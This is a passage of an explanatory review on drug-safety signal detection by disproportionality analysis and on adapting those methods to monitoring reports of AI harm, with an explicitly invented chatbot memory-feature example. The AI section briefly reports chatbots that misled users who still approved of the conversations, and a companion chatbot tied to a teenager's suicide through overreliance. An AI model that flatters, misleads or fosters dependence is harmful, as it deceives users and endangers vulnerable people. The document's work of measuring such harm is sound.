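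This approach makes even one false signal for a harmless drug unlikely, but it can miss many real signals. False discovery control is more lenient. It caps the expected share of false signals among all signals, usually at 5%, which means aiming for 95% precision. Bayesian methods can estimate this share because they give each pair a probability of having no true excess. If three flagged pairs have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 9%, the estimated share is their average, 4%. The analyst chooses the limit that flags the most pairs while keeping this average below 5%.

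The 95% precision is far above the figures for guard models, but it is for a much easier task. A signal counts as true here if people really do report the drug and the event together more often than expected, whatever the reason. The method could therefore meet its target even if most of the flagged drugs did not cause the reported events.

### Borrowing from similar drugs

New drugs and very rare reactions produce few reports, so the methods above mostly lack the statistical power to find signals for them. Huang and Chakraborty try to make up for the shortage with reports on similar drugs, much as Balashankar and colleagues used examples from known harm categories to train a classifier for a new one.

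Their model estimates two patterns of reactions for each statin, one specific to that drug and one common to all statins. The ratio for each drug-reaction pair comes from one of these patterns, and the data determine how often the model uses each pattern. If people often report muscle breakdown with several widely used statins, the model can flag it for a rarely used one from fewer reports.

In simulations with moderately similar drugs, the model found up to twice as many true signals as existing methods, and the share of false signals stayed below 5%. When the drugs were very similar, it found at least 70% of the true signals once their ratio reached 1.7, while the other methods didn't reach 70% even at a ratio of 3. When the drugs had little in common, sharing helped little or not at all.

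The table shows how many signals each method found in the real FAERS data. Fluvastatin and lovastatin have fewer reports than the other statins.

| Method | Fluvastatin | Lovastatin | All six statins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | 26 | 11 | 402 |
| GPS, with false discovery control | 60 | 30 | 762 |
| IC, with false discovery control | 68 | 37 | 909 |
| Flexible Bayesian model, each drug separately | 122 | 59 | 1,252 |
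| Flexible Bayesian model, shared between drugs | 136 | 90 | 1,388 |

Most of the increase over GPS comes from the more flexible model. Sharing between drugs adds 136 signals, or 11%, although for lovastatin it adds more than half. The new signals for lovastatin include tingling and numbness, which earlier research had also linked to the drug.

Nobody knows how many of the 1,388 signals reflect a real effect of the drugs, so more signals aren't necessarily better. The model also tests for any ratio above 1, so the list can include associations that are certain but slight. It's also unclear which of the simulations the real statins resemble. Huang and Chakraborty show that the numbers of reports for each reaction are correlated between statins, at about 0.4 to 0.68, but even unrelated drugs would show some correlation because common complaints such as headaches appear in reports on most drugs.

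A model that shares information between similar drugs would tend to help when the drugs carry the same risk, but to spread unwarranted suspicion when they don't. Regulators already knew that two older statins could cause severe muscle breakdown, and according to Huang and Chakraborty this helped them recognise the same danger early in cerivastatin, which left the US market within four years. The resemblance between the painkillers rofecoxib and celecoxib, however, was misleading. After rofecoxib left the market because it raised the risk of heart disease, the closely related celecoxib came under suspicion. A ten-year trial with about 24,000 patients eventually found that celecoxib's risk was comparable to that of ibuprofen and naproxen.

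Analysts can also combine evidence from related reactions. MedDRA arranges its terms in a hierarchy, from specific diagnoses up to whole organ systems, and *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) uses this structure to detect signals. If reporters describe the same muscle damage under several neighbouring terms, each term may have too few reports to stand out, but the combined reports might be enough.

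Researchers with ordinary resources can use these methods. *pvEBayes* (2025) is free software for several of the empirical Bayes methods. Huang and Chakraborty's model takes about 48 minutes on the statin data, and GPS takes about a second. The longer run time is acceptable for a group of related drugs but would be slow for a whole database.

### What the ratio leaves out

These methods all measure how unusual a pattern of reporting is. They can't show how common a reaction is, because the number of people who took the drug isn't in the table. The 2% in the first example is the share of the drug's reports that name the event, not the share of patients who suffer it. Eight cases would be 1 in 1,250 if 10,000 people took the drug, but 1 in 1.25 million if ten million did, and the ratio would be about 10 either way. There may also be many more cases that nobody reported.

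The ratio can't rank drugs by danger either. If the drug also makes people sick and this brings in another 400 reports, the PRR for the original event falls from 10 to 5, even though just as many patients suffer it.

A high ratio also doesn't show that the drug is the cause. The patients' underlying illness might be responsible, or publicity might have prompted more reports. Using several measures doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same data. Lin and colleagues accepted a signal only if the ROR, the PRR, the IC and an empirical Bayes measure all agreed, but all four use the same counts from the same reports, so a bias in the reporting would affect every one of them. Their signals for the blood pressure drug spironolactone included endometriosis in men, a diagnosis so rare that a few odd or miscoded reports could produce a very high ratio.

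For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat disproportionality as a first screen. Reviewers then have to check whether the reaction is already known, for example from the drug's official product information, and read the individual reports to judge whether the drug could plausibly have caused it. They look at details such as how soon the illness began after the first dose and what else the patient was taking. To estimate how often a reaction occurs, researchers need data that also cover patients who had no problems. The FDA's Sentinel programme provides such data from health insurance claims.

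Every quarter, the FDA publishes a list of potential signals it has found in the reports. It stresses that being on the list doesn't mean a drug has the risk, and it doesn't advise patients to stop taking the drug while it evaluates the risk. Each entry stays open until the evaluation is finished. The agency may then decide that no action is necessary, change the drug's label, require new safety measures, ask for more data, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn.

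## Why do so many drug-safety signals turn out false or unverified?

Most published signals never get a published follow-up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for papers in which researchers had searched voluntary reports for any new side effects of a drug, without starting from a particular suspicion. They screened 414 titles and abstracts and included 20 papers, which contained 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs. They then searched the medical literature for each drug and reaction and read the articles citing the original papers. Half of the papers had at least seven citations, but Loke and colleagues found no study that confirmed any of the 56 reactions.

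A signal is false only if someone has looked properly and found no added risk. For instance, ALS, a fatal nerve disease, appeared unusually often in reports on statins, but an FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increased risk (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*). Only a few of the 56 signals have evidence against them. For example, a later study of patients found no link between two antiviral drugs and bad pregnancy outcomes, which counts against a signal for miscarriage. Nobody seems to have checked most of the others, at least in public, so some of these unverified signals may be real.

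According to *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), the FDA listed 603 potential signals from 2008 to 2019 and had resolved 413 of them by the end of 2021. Of the resolved signals, 78% led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. But a label change doesn't prove that the drug causes the reaction, and Cutroneo and colleagues note that labels list some reactions only as a precaution. In a subset of 57 resolved signals with relevant published research, at least one study supported the FDA's decision in only 17 cases. The agency may have had good unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on weak evidence.

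### Chance and repeated reports

Chance produces many false signals when researchers test many pairs of drugs and events. A pair with no true association passes the usual threshold for the reporting odds ratio (ROR) about 2.5% of the time, so testing 10,000 such pairs gives about 250 false signals. Requiring at least three reports of a pair removes some of them.

Among the papers Loke and colleagues found, one reported seven signals for the antipsychotic paliperidone, including gum inflammation, fibroids and spinal disc problems. These share no obvious mechanism, and one would expect a list like this from chance, though nobody has tested whether chance explains it. Anyone can download the data, run hundreds of comparisons with an online calculator, and write up the ones that pass. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 studies, most of which had not dealt adequately with multiple testing.

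Shrinkage and false discovery control can largely solve this problem, but they don't help when the reports themselves are misleading.

The simplest false signals come from duplicate reports. The earlier drug had ten reports, one of which named the event, and the lower limit of its information component (IC) was −2.3, far from a signal. If the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer each report that one case and nobody notices the duplication, the lower limit rises to 0.7, so a single patient produces a statistical signal despite the shrinkage.

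*Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an estimate that 2.5% of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates. The share was 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from published articles. Doctors tend to write articles about rare and striking reactions, so reports of those reactions are probably the most likely to be duplicated. The estimate covers only the half of reports that had enough detail to check.

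Duplicate reports are hard to remove. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* discarded 3.4 million of 21.6 million FDA records by keeping only the latest version of each numbered case, but this doesn't catch a patient who appears under two case numbers. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* found that duplicates in the FDA's database often disagree on the fields that staff would use to match them. A commentary on a study of cancer drugs, *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors*, uses duplicates as its main example and attributes much of the difficulty to incomplete records. VigiBase is getting a statistical model for finding duplicates, described in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, but no model can match two reports that lack the necessary details.

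### Publicity brings in reports

People are more likely to report a reaction after reading about it. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) studied this for semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began a widely publicised review of whether such drugs cause suicidal thoughts. Panic attacks made up 6.7 of every 10,000 FDA reports on semaglutide from 2018 to 2022, and 42.0 of every 10,000 in 2023 and 2024.

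The researchers compared semaglutide with two other diabetes drugs and with all other drugs. They adjusted for age, sex and the condition the drug was meant to treat, then repeated the analysis on reports from before the review.

| Compared with | ROR, unadjusted | ROR, adjusted | ROR, adjusted, before July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Empagliflozin | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
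| All other drugs | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

An alarming ratio of 5 drops to almost nothing. Melamed and colleagues also reviewed 12 other studies and found no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety, either in the trials or in the studies comparing semaglutide with similar drugs.

Still, the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The published shares imply only about ten panic attack reports on semaglutide from 2018 to 2022. The interval for the 1.4 runs from 0.7 to 2.75, which doesn't rule out panic attacks being reported more than twice as often as with dulaglutide. Use of semaglutide for weight loss also grew over these years, so the later reports may come from a different group of patients. Publicity probably explains much of the jump, but the data can't separate its effect from that of the change in patients.

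Publicity about one drug can also affect reports about others. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of cerivastatin, whose withdrawal was followed by a rise in reports of muscle breakdown for other statins too.

### The illness or the drug?

Patients take drugs because they are ill, and the illness may cause the reported event, a problem called confounding by indication. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so pancreatitis will appear unusually often in reports on diabetes drugs even if none of them causes it.

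Acute kidney injury with SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, may be such a case. Hammad and colleagues describe how early analyses found a signal that disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with others that similar patients take. Later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may even protect the kidneys.

Some of the signals in Loke and colleagues' list may have the same explanation. The most cited paper, with 61 citations, linked esketamine, which doctors prescribe for severe depression, to suicidal thoughts. Another paper linked the antibiotic doxycycline to ectopic pregnancy, vaginal bleeding and overstimulated ovaries. Clinics sometimes give doxycycline during fertility treatment, which can cause all three. The fertility treatment seems a likelier cause than the antibiotic, although we can't confirm that from the published counts.

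The other medicines named in a report can suggest what caused a signal. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found a signal for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide. A later review, *Neuropsychiatric Safety of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Tirzepatide*, gives its ROR as 1.45. The signal disappeared when the researchers excluded reports that also named an antidepressant, which suggests that existing depression was responsible. But the researchers thought semaglutide might affect people with psychiatric disorders differently, and they proposed a precaution on the label. Voluntary reports can't show which explanation is right because they don't include the depressed patients who took semaglutide without trouble.

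### How one drug can hide another

Some biases hide real reactions. Suppose a database has 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them name a particular event. One drug has 5,000 reports, and 900 of them name the event. A second drug has 200 reports, and three of them name it.

| | Event's share of the second drug's reports | Event's share of other reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 |
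| Without the dominant drug | 1.5% | 0.10% | about 15 |

With all the reports included, the second drug falls below the usual threshold of 2. It easily passes once the dominant drug's reports are removed, even though its own reports are the same. The dominant drug's reports had made the event look common, an effect called masking.

Masking can be severe. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* studied the death of bone tissue outside the jaw. Its 34 control drugs should have no link to the condition, so their RORs should be close to 1, but the median was 0.16. A few groups of drugs dominated the reports, including HIV drugs that were the subject of lawsuits. Removing the bone drugs and HIV drugs behind 58% of the cases raised the median to 0.38, and removing steroids as well raised it to 0.44. The paper estimates that masking lowered the ratios about 5.5-fold, so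 a drug with five times the expected number of reports would still have looked safer than average.

*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report. Masking therefore remains a concern for anyone looking for rare harms. Repeating the analysis without the dominant drugs can help, but one has to know which drugs to exclude, and in the osteonecrosis study this removed only about half of the masking. A low ratio is thus poor evidence that a drug is safe, let alone that it protects against the event.

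### Scoring the methods on known answers

To measure how often a method errs, researchers need drug-event pairs whose answer is known. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used a reference set of 165 true and 234 false pairs. It covers 181 drugs and four events (heart attack, bleeding in the stomach or gut, acute kidney injury and acute liver injury). The set's creators had sorted the pairs by reviewing the literature and drug labels. Khouri and colleagues calculated RORs from more than 21 million VigiBase reports in seven ways, five of which appear below.

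| Analysis | True pairs missed | False pairs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59 | 17 | 64% | 86% |
| Reports from health professionals only | 71 | 14 | 57% | 87% |
| Compared only with drugs for similar conditions | 86 | 39 | 48% | 67% |
| First five years on the market only | 99 | 8 | 40% | 89% |
| Counting every drug the patient took | 40 | 88 | 76% | 59% |

The standard analysis misses more than a third of the true reactions. Its precision is 86%, but on a set where 41% of the pairs are true. The share of true pairs must be far lower when researchers search a whole database for new reactions. If it were 1 in 100, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 8%. A guard model raises mostly false alarms about a rare harm for the same reason.

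The reference set is also easier than the real task in one respect, because its true reactions were already documented and doctors who know of a reaction may be quicker to report it. But it includes heart attacks and bleeding, which are common, and voluntary reports are better suited to rare events. Some of the pairs labeled false may be true.

Disproportionality also detects a larger share of true pairs when each pair has more reports. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, it found 60% of the true pairs with at least five reports and 74% of those with at least 15. Its precision was 93% or higher, but that figure again depends on the mix of pairs in the test.

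Loke and colleagues describe two studies that tested whether a larger reporting odds ratio (ROR) means a larger risk. One compared RORs for 125 side effects of six drugs with the results of systematic reviews, mostly of trials, and found only a weak correlation. The other found a significant correlation with the results of studies of patients, but it used only 15 drug-reaction pairs, all well established, so the correlation may not hold for newly suspected reactions.

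### Choosing a better comparison

To deal with confounding by indication, researchers usually compare a drug with others that treat the same illness. This seems to have worked for SGLT2 inhibitors and helped with semaglutide. But in Khouri and colleagues' test, restricting the comparison this way missed more true reactions and flagged more false ones.

One reason may be that related drugs often share side effects. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that if a cancer drug harms the heart, the signal can disappear in a comparison with other cancer drugs, because many of them harm the heart too. The semaglutide study chose its comparators for a specific question, while Khouri and colleagues applied one rule to every drug. So a restricted comparison is more useful for testing a particular explanation than as a default. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using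 restricted comparisons as a check.

Stratifying means calculating the ratio separately for groups such as men and women, or for each country. It can remove a misleading difference between the groups, but it leaves fewer reports in each one. Within a drug's first five years on the market, 52% of Khouri and colleagues' pairs had no reports or too few to calculate an ROR. Hammad and colleagues warn that small subgroups produce unstable ratios, so stratifying is hardly practical for a reaction with three or four reports.

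Khouri and colleagues ran all seven analyses on each drug-reaction pair and counted how many gave a signal. The median count was five for true reactions and zero for false ones. About 60% of pairs gave a signal in some analyses but not in others, so a researcher who wants a particular answer can often get it by choosing which analysis to run. Publishing all seven results would make this harder and help readers judge how likely a signal is to be true.

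### Reading the reports

The statistics leave out most of what a report contains. Since 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, has used a score called vigiRank that also counts how many reports are detailed, are recent or include a written account of the case, and how many countries they come from. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) compared it with the centre's earlier method.

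| Method | Pairs that staff assessed | Accepted as signals |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 | 1,592 | 19 (1.2%) |
| vigiRank, 2014 | 194 | 6 (3.1%) |

Staff had to review about 84 drug-reaction pairs to find one signal with the old method and about 32 with the new one. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it is based on six signals, and the staff and working methods had also changed in the meantime. Staff accepted a signal only if they considered it new and strong enough to warn the member countries, and they would have rejected a reaction already on the label, so the other pairs weren't necessarily false.

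Reviewers often use the Naranjo scale, a ten-question questionnaire from 1981, to judge whether a drug caused one patient's illness. Each answer scores between −1 and 2 points. The drug gets 2 points if the illness began after the patient took it, 1 if the patient improved after stopping it, 2 if no other cause is likely, 1 if there are earlier conclusive reports of the same reaction, and 2 if the symptoms returned when the patient took the drug again. Reviewers rate the drug's role as "definite" for a total of 9 or more, "probable" for 5 to 8, "possible" for 1 to 4 and "doubtful" for 0 or less.

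The scale makes reviewers ask the same questions every time, but new and fatal reactions, which regulators most want to find, are harder to score highly. Suppose a patient dies soon after taking a new drug and doctors find no other cause. The case scores 4, or "possible". It can't earn points for recovery after stopping the drug or for a reaction to taking it again, and nobody has reported the reaction before. Objective evidence of the event would add one point and make the case "probable".

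Many reports also lack facts that reviewers need. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, outside researchers may have to file a freedom of information request to read the written accounts. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents assess single reports. The system could save reviewers time, but it can't supply a date or a medical history that the reporter left out.

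### Checking people who took the drug

The strongest check uses data that also cover people who took the drug without problems. The suspected link between semaglutide's class of drugs and suicide shows how much data this can require. The FDA (2026) says it began investigating in July 2023 after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior. Individual trials had too few cases to be conclusive, so the agency pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients. It also used insurance claims from its Sentinel programme to compare self-harm among 1.16 million new users of these drugs and 1.08 million new users of SGLT2 inhibitors. Neither study found an increased risk, and in January 2026 the agency asked companies to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior from three weight-loss drugs. That warning had come from experience with older weight-loss drugs, not from these reports.

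Few signals get this much attention. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists 11 newly identified signals that the FDA evaluated in Sentinel over three years. From 2008 to 2019, the agency listed a median of 48 potential signals a year from voluntary reports alone. The periods differ and some of the 11 came from other sources, but at these rates Sentinel could check fewer than one in ten. The academic signals that Loke and colleagues followed up would add to the number left unchecked.

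Sentinel studies support some safety signals and not others. A pregnancy registry had suggested that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, might cause heart defects in babies, but Sentinel's data showed no link. In another case, a published report of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant led to a Sentinel study of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. The FDA changed the labels of the whole class based on the study's results and other evidence.

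Sentinel holds records on 371 million patient identifiers, but its data aren't enough to investigate every suspected drug risk. Insurance claims lack clinical detail, and the FDA has judged them insufficient for studying some reactions because they don't record the outcome well enough. For a very rare reaction, even a large group of patients may include too few cases. A signal can stay unverified because nobody tried to verify it or because the available data were inadequate.

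### Too many papers?

Researchers disagree about what to do with the growing number of disproportionality papers, which are easy to produce. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 such studies, in which 78% lacked clear definitions of the cases, reactions or comparison drugs, and 32% didn't define what counted as a signal. According to Loke and colleagues, 40% used causal language in the abstract or conclusion.

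One response is READUS-PV, a reporting guideline published in 2024. Experts from universities, industry and regulators agreed on a checklist of what a paper should disclose, such as how it defined cases, chose comparison drugs and handled bias. It doesn't cover how to do the analysis. Melamed and colleagues followed it, and their study shows how informative a careful paper can be. But someone could also complete the checklist for a badly confounded analysis, and the disclosures would only make the confounding easier to spot.

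Hammad and colleagues welcome READUS-PV but think it falls well short of what is needed. They note that nobody has shown it reduces false signals. They also object to calling disproportionality a "study design", because it has no true control group and can't estimate risk. They suggest that journals stop publishing papers that rely on disproportionality without clinical and other evidence, and they want a group led by regulators to set limits on what researchers share publicly. They worry most that false alarms will scare patients away from useful drugs.

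All four work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in fewer public alarms. But their criticism of the papers is well founded, and Cutroneo and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and hospitals, make many of the same criticisms. The proposal to limit what researchers share is harder to defend. Regulators already act on evidence that outsiders can't see, as the FDA's record suggests, and independent analyses are one of the few checks on them. Khouri and colleagues' proposal seems better. They want researchers to register their plans in advance and publish a whole set of analyses, which would discourage selective reporting without hiding a signal that might be real.

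Many researchers could also test their signals in a second database. An October 2026 editorial, *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, introduces nine papers based on the FDA's reports, and only one of them also used another country's data. A signal that appears in both countries' data is less likely to come from American publicity or lawsuits, but it could still come from the illness itself, which patients in both countries have.

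## Do drug-safety methods work on reports of AI harm?

No published study appears to have tested the disproportionality statistics used in drug safety on reports of AI harm, although the calculations would work on any collection of reports that name a product and a problem. Researchers have examined the reports, and most of the public ones are poorly suited to these methods. AI companies hold much better data.

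### A worked example

A model version or feature replaces the drug, and a harm category replaces the adverse event. A user's flag or a published incident serves as the spontaneous report. Exposure is the number of conversations instead of patients.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company adds a memory feature that lets its chatbot recall earlier conversations. Over the next month, users send in 50,000 reports of all kinds, and staff assign each one to a category. Of these, 600 come from conversations with memory on, 180 concern emotional reliance, and 12 fit both descriptions.

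| | Emotional reliance | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Memory off | 168 | 49,232 | 49,400 |
| Total | 180 | 49,820 | 50,000 |

The expected count is 600 × 180 / 50,000, or 2.2, so the company received 5.6 times as many joint reports as expected. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5.9, chi-squared is about 46, and the lower limit of the information component (IC) is 1.3. The pair passes all the usual thresholds.

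A safety team should treat this as a reason to investigate. The team would first remove duplicates, since one upset user might flag six replies in the same conversation. It would check whether the reports followed a news story. It would also have to consider that lonely people may be the most likely to turn on a feature that makes the chatbot a better companion, the AI equivalent of confounding by indication. Then it would read the 12 conversations, if the company's privacy rules allow it. Drug reviewers often have only a short, incomplete form, but the company may have the whole exchange.

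### What usage logs add

Drug databases lack figures on exposure, as *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains, but an AI company can look up its own. Suppose its users had 100 million conversations that month. The table shows two possibilities for how many of those conversations had memory on.

| Conversations with memory on | Reliance reports per million, memory on | Reliance reports per million, memory off | Ratio |
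|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 million | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The PRR is 5.9 in both cases. But if 10 million conversations had memory on, people reported emotional reliance less often with memory than without it. Memory and emotional reliance stood out as a pair only because the reporting rate for other problems was lower by an even larger factor with memory on, perhaps because memory had fixed some common complaints.

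The company can also look for harm that nobody reported, by labeling a sample of conversations with and without memory. Better still, it can turn memory on for a random half of its users, so that lonely people are equally common in both groups. Few drug trials are large enough to detect a doubling of a very rare risk, but this experiment could be, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week.

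Outsiders can't do any of this without the company's help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, may not be able to track how their models are used either.

Knowing exposure still leaves the problem that some people report more readily than others. The closest published method deals with this directly. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports about a system with its share of the people who use it. If the group is over-represented by a factor β, and its members file at most b times as many reports per harm as the average user, then:

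group's risk / average risk ≥ β / b

In the example, if 1 million conversations had memory on, they made up 1% of all conversations but 6.7% of the reliance reports, so β is 6.7. Even if people with memory on report twice as readily, their risk is at least 3.3 times the average, ignoring chance. If 10 million conversations had memory on, β is 0.67 and there is no excess of reports.

Dai and colleagues also give a formula for the share of a group that was actually harmed:

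share harmed = (β − false reporting) / (true reporting − false reporting)

True reporting is how often harmed members of the group file a report, and false reporting is how often unharmed members do. Both are relative to the average reporting rate of all users. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with people's reports in place of a guard model's flags, and it has the same weakness. For a rare harm, the result depends heavily on the false reporting rate, which we can't determine from the reports alone.

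The method suits a live stream of reports because a team can repeat the test after each new report while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm within a set limit. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data from which they were first identified. These results are encouraging, but both tests had known answers and neither involved chatbots. The method also looks for groups of people whom one system harms disproportionately, while disproportionality analysis compares many products and many harms.

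### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug usually keeps the same active ingredient while it is on sale, but AI systems change often. OpenAI's August and October 2025 models behaved very differently on its emotional reliance test. Even in medicine, *From model failure to system harm* reports that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in one analysis had received software updates.

Frequent updates leave few reports for each version. If the company in the example released four versions that month and the reports were divided evenly among them, each version would have three joint reports where 0.54 are expected. The IC's lower limit would drop to −0.3, so none of the four would be a signal. Combining the versions restores the signal but can hide one bad version. If all 12 reports came from the same version, its ratio would be 22, while the combined ratio would still be 5.6. A model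 that shares information between similar products, like the one Huang and Chakraborty built for statins, might work well for successive versions of a chatbot.

Splitting the reports among four overlapping harm categories would have the same effect as splitting them among four versions. Drug regulators limit this problem with a shared dictionary, MedDRA, but AI researchers tend to write their own categories. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 700 incidents and sorted 68 harmful conversations into ten categories. These are written from the viewpoint of the business running the chatbot, so one is "brand damaging conduct". A chatbot that encourages self-harm falls under "vulnerable individual misguidance". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has eleven categories of harm to individual children, puts self-harm under "psychological".

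Jiao and colleagues show that coding is hard even with a single dictionary. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 86% of them from a news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 112 incidents (8.4%), the reports had too little information to assign a category of harm to an individual. A two-by-two table would have to leave these incidents out, which could bias the result if some harms tend to be reported more vaguely than others.

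Two team members coded the incidents independently. On a sample of 150, their agreement on the harm category was 0.73 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Their agreement on what had gone wrong was 0.67. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional.

The coding rules also affect the counts, because each incident could have only one individual harm. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot, and the researchers coded the harm as "loss of life". They recorded overreliance as the cause, so the case doesn't add to their count of dependency harms. Anyone using that count to look for a link between companion chatbots and dependency would miss one of the most widely reported cases. A drug report avoids this problem because it can list several reactions.

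Organised reporting could also create false signals. In the example, ten people acting together would have been enough. They might be competitors, or users angry that the company had retired an older model. There seems to be no good evidence on how often this happens. A company can at least check whether the accounts are new and whether the conversations are real. These checks are harder for a public database that accepts reports from anyone.

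The opposite problem, harm that nobody reports, is probably larger. Users in the study by Sharma and colleagues tended to approve of conversations that had apparently misled them. Jiao and colleagues note that harms such as dependency build up in private and rarely produce a single event to report. The victim may also not be a user. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, and a report button inside the app would not have helped girls who had never opened it.

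### What news reports miss

Some AI products already fall under a traditional reporting system. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 reports in the FDA's medical device database to 823 AI devices. The vast majority concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose. If AI devices were compared with one another, those two would largely determine what looked normal and could mask problems with the rest. Many of the reports may not describe harm. *From model failure to system harm* examined a separate set of 266 reports on such devices and found that only 16% described harm.

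For other AI systems, the main public records are collections of news stories. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 in October 2025. The OECD's monitor uses machine learning to find incidents in the news. Either count can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested in it.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to tell these explanations apart using methods that health agencies use to track epidemics. They wanted to place each kind of harm in one of six phases: no known cases, rare, expanding rapidly, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, and rare because controls work. A rapidly expanding harm might need immediate investigation, while a rare one might need only monitoring.

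Their main test used 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, which had appeared in 565 news reports between July 2014 and February 2025. The method makes three corrections before it assigns a phase:

1. It estimates how many recent incidents are still missing because of reporting delays. The average delay was 170 days, but the fitted curve implies a median of only about 17, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. If half of all incidents appear within 17 days, two known incidents from 17 days ago suggest a true total of about four.
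2. It divides the number of incidents by exposure, here the miles that autonomous cars drove in California.
3. It adjusts for publicity, using the number of Google searches on the topic. The researchers did this for deepfakes but not for cars, because they judged that bursts of news about crashes were too short to distort the trend.

California provides an unusually good check on the results because companies testing autonomous cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the news-based incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. They give the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span only 74.

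The two records hardly matched. The database had at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for a lag of up to six months raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers assigned phases to each record separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.06).

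Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months could never match a record with regular collisions. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed about a third of the time. The news-based incidents also seem to have included Teslas under human supervision and crashes outside California, which the mandatory reports wouldn't cover. A fairer comparison might have produced a better match, but the database had at most four incidents a month, which is very little data.

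The mileage figures were more useful. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents found in news reports stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the risk per mile may not have changed.

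They conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the model's output as one piece of evidence. To show how this might work, they read the reports themselves and picked three turning points for California. Waymo's first incident came in 2016, its competitor Cruise began to appear in 2022, and Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The last two matched important changes in the mandatory data.

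This is a reasonable way to read sparse data, but it isn't much evidence that expert panels work. The paper describes no panel, and its authors had already analysed the mandatory reports. Their reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, but a monitoring system should be able to detect when they do. A proper test would have several experts judge the phases without seeing the mandatory reports, then compare their answers with the collision data.

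No mandatory record exists for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents and used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a rough measure of exposure. After the corrections, they found a lasting increase from March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. This result held when they varied the settings. Their classification of the problem was less stable. Their six-phase rules labelled deepfakes common but controlled, and they overrode that label because they knew of nothing that had brought the problem under control.

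Labels like these can spread quickly. Four days after the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Comparing harm with exposure

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ask a simpler question. They compare two periods to see whether exposure and harm per use went up or down, rather than assigning a phase to every month.

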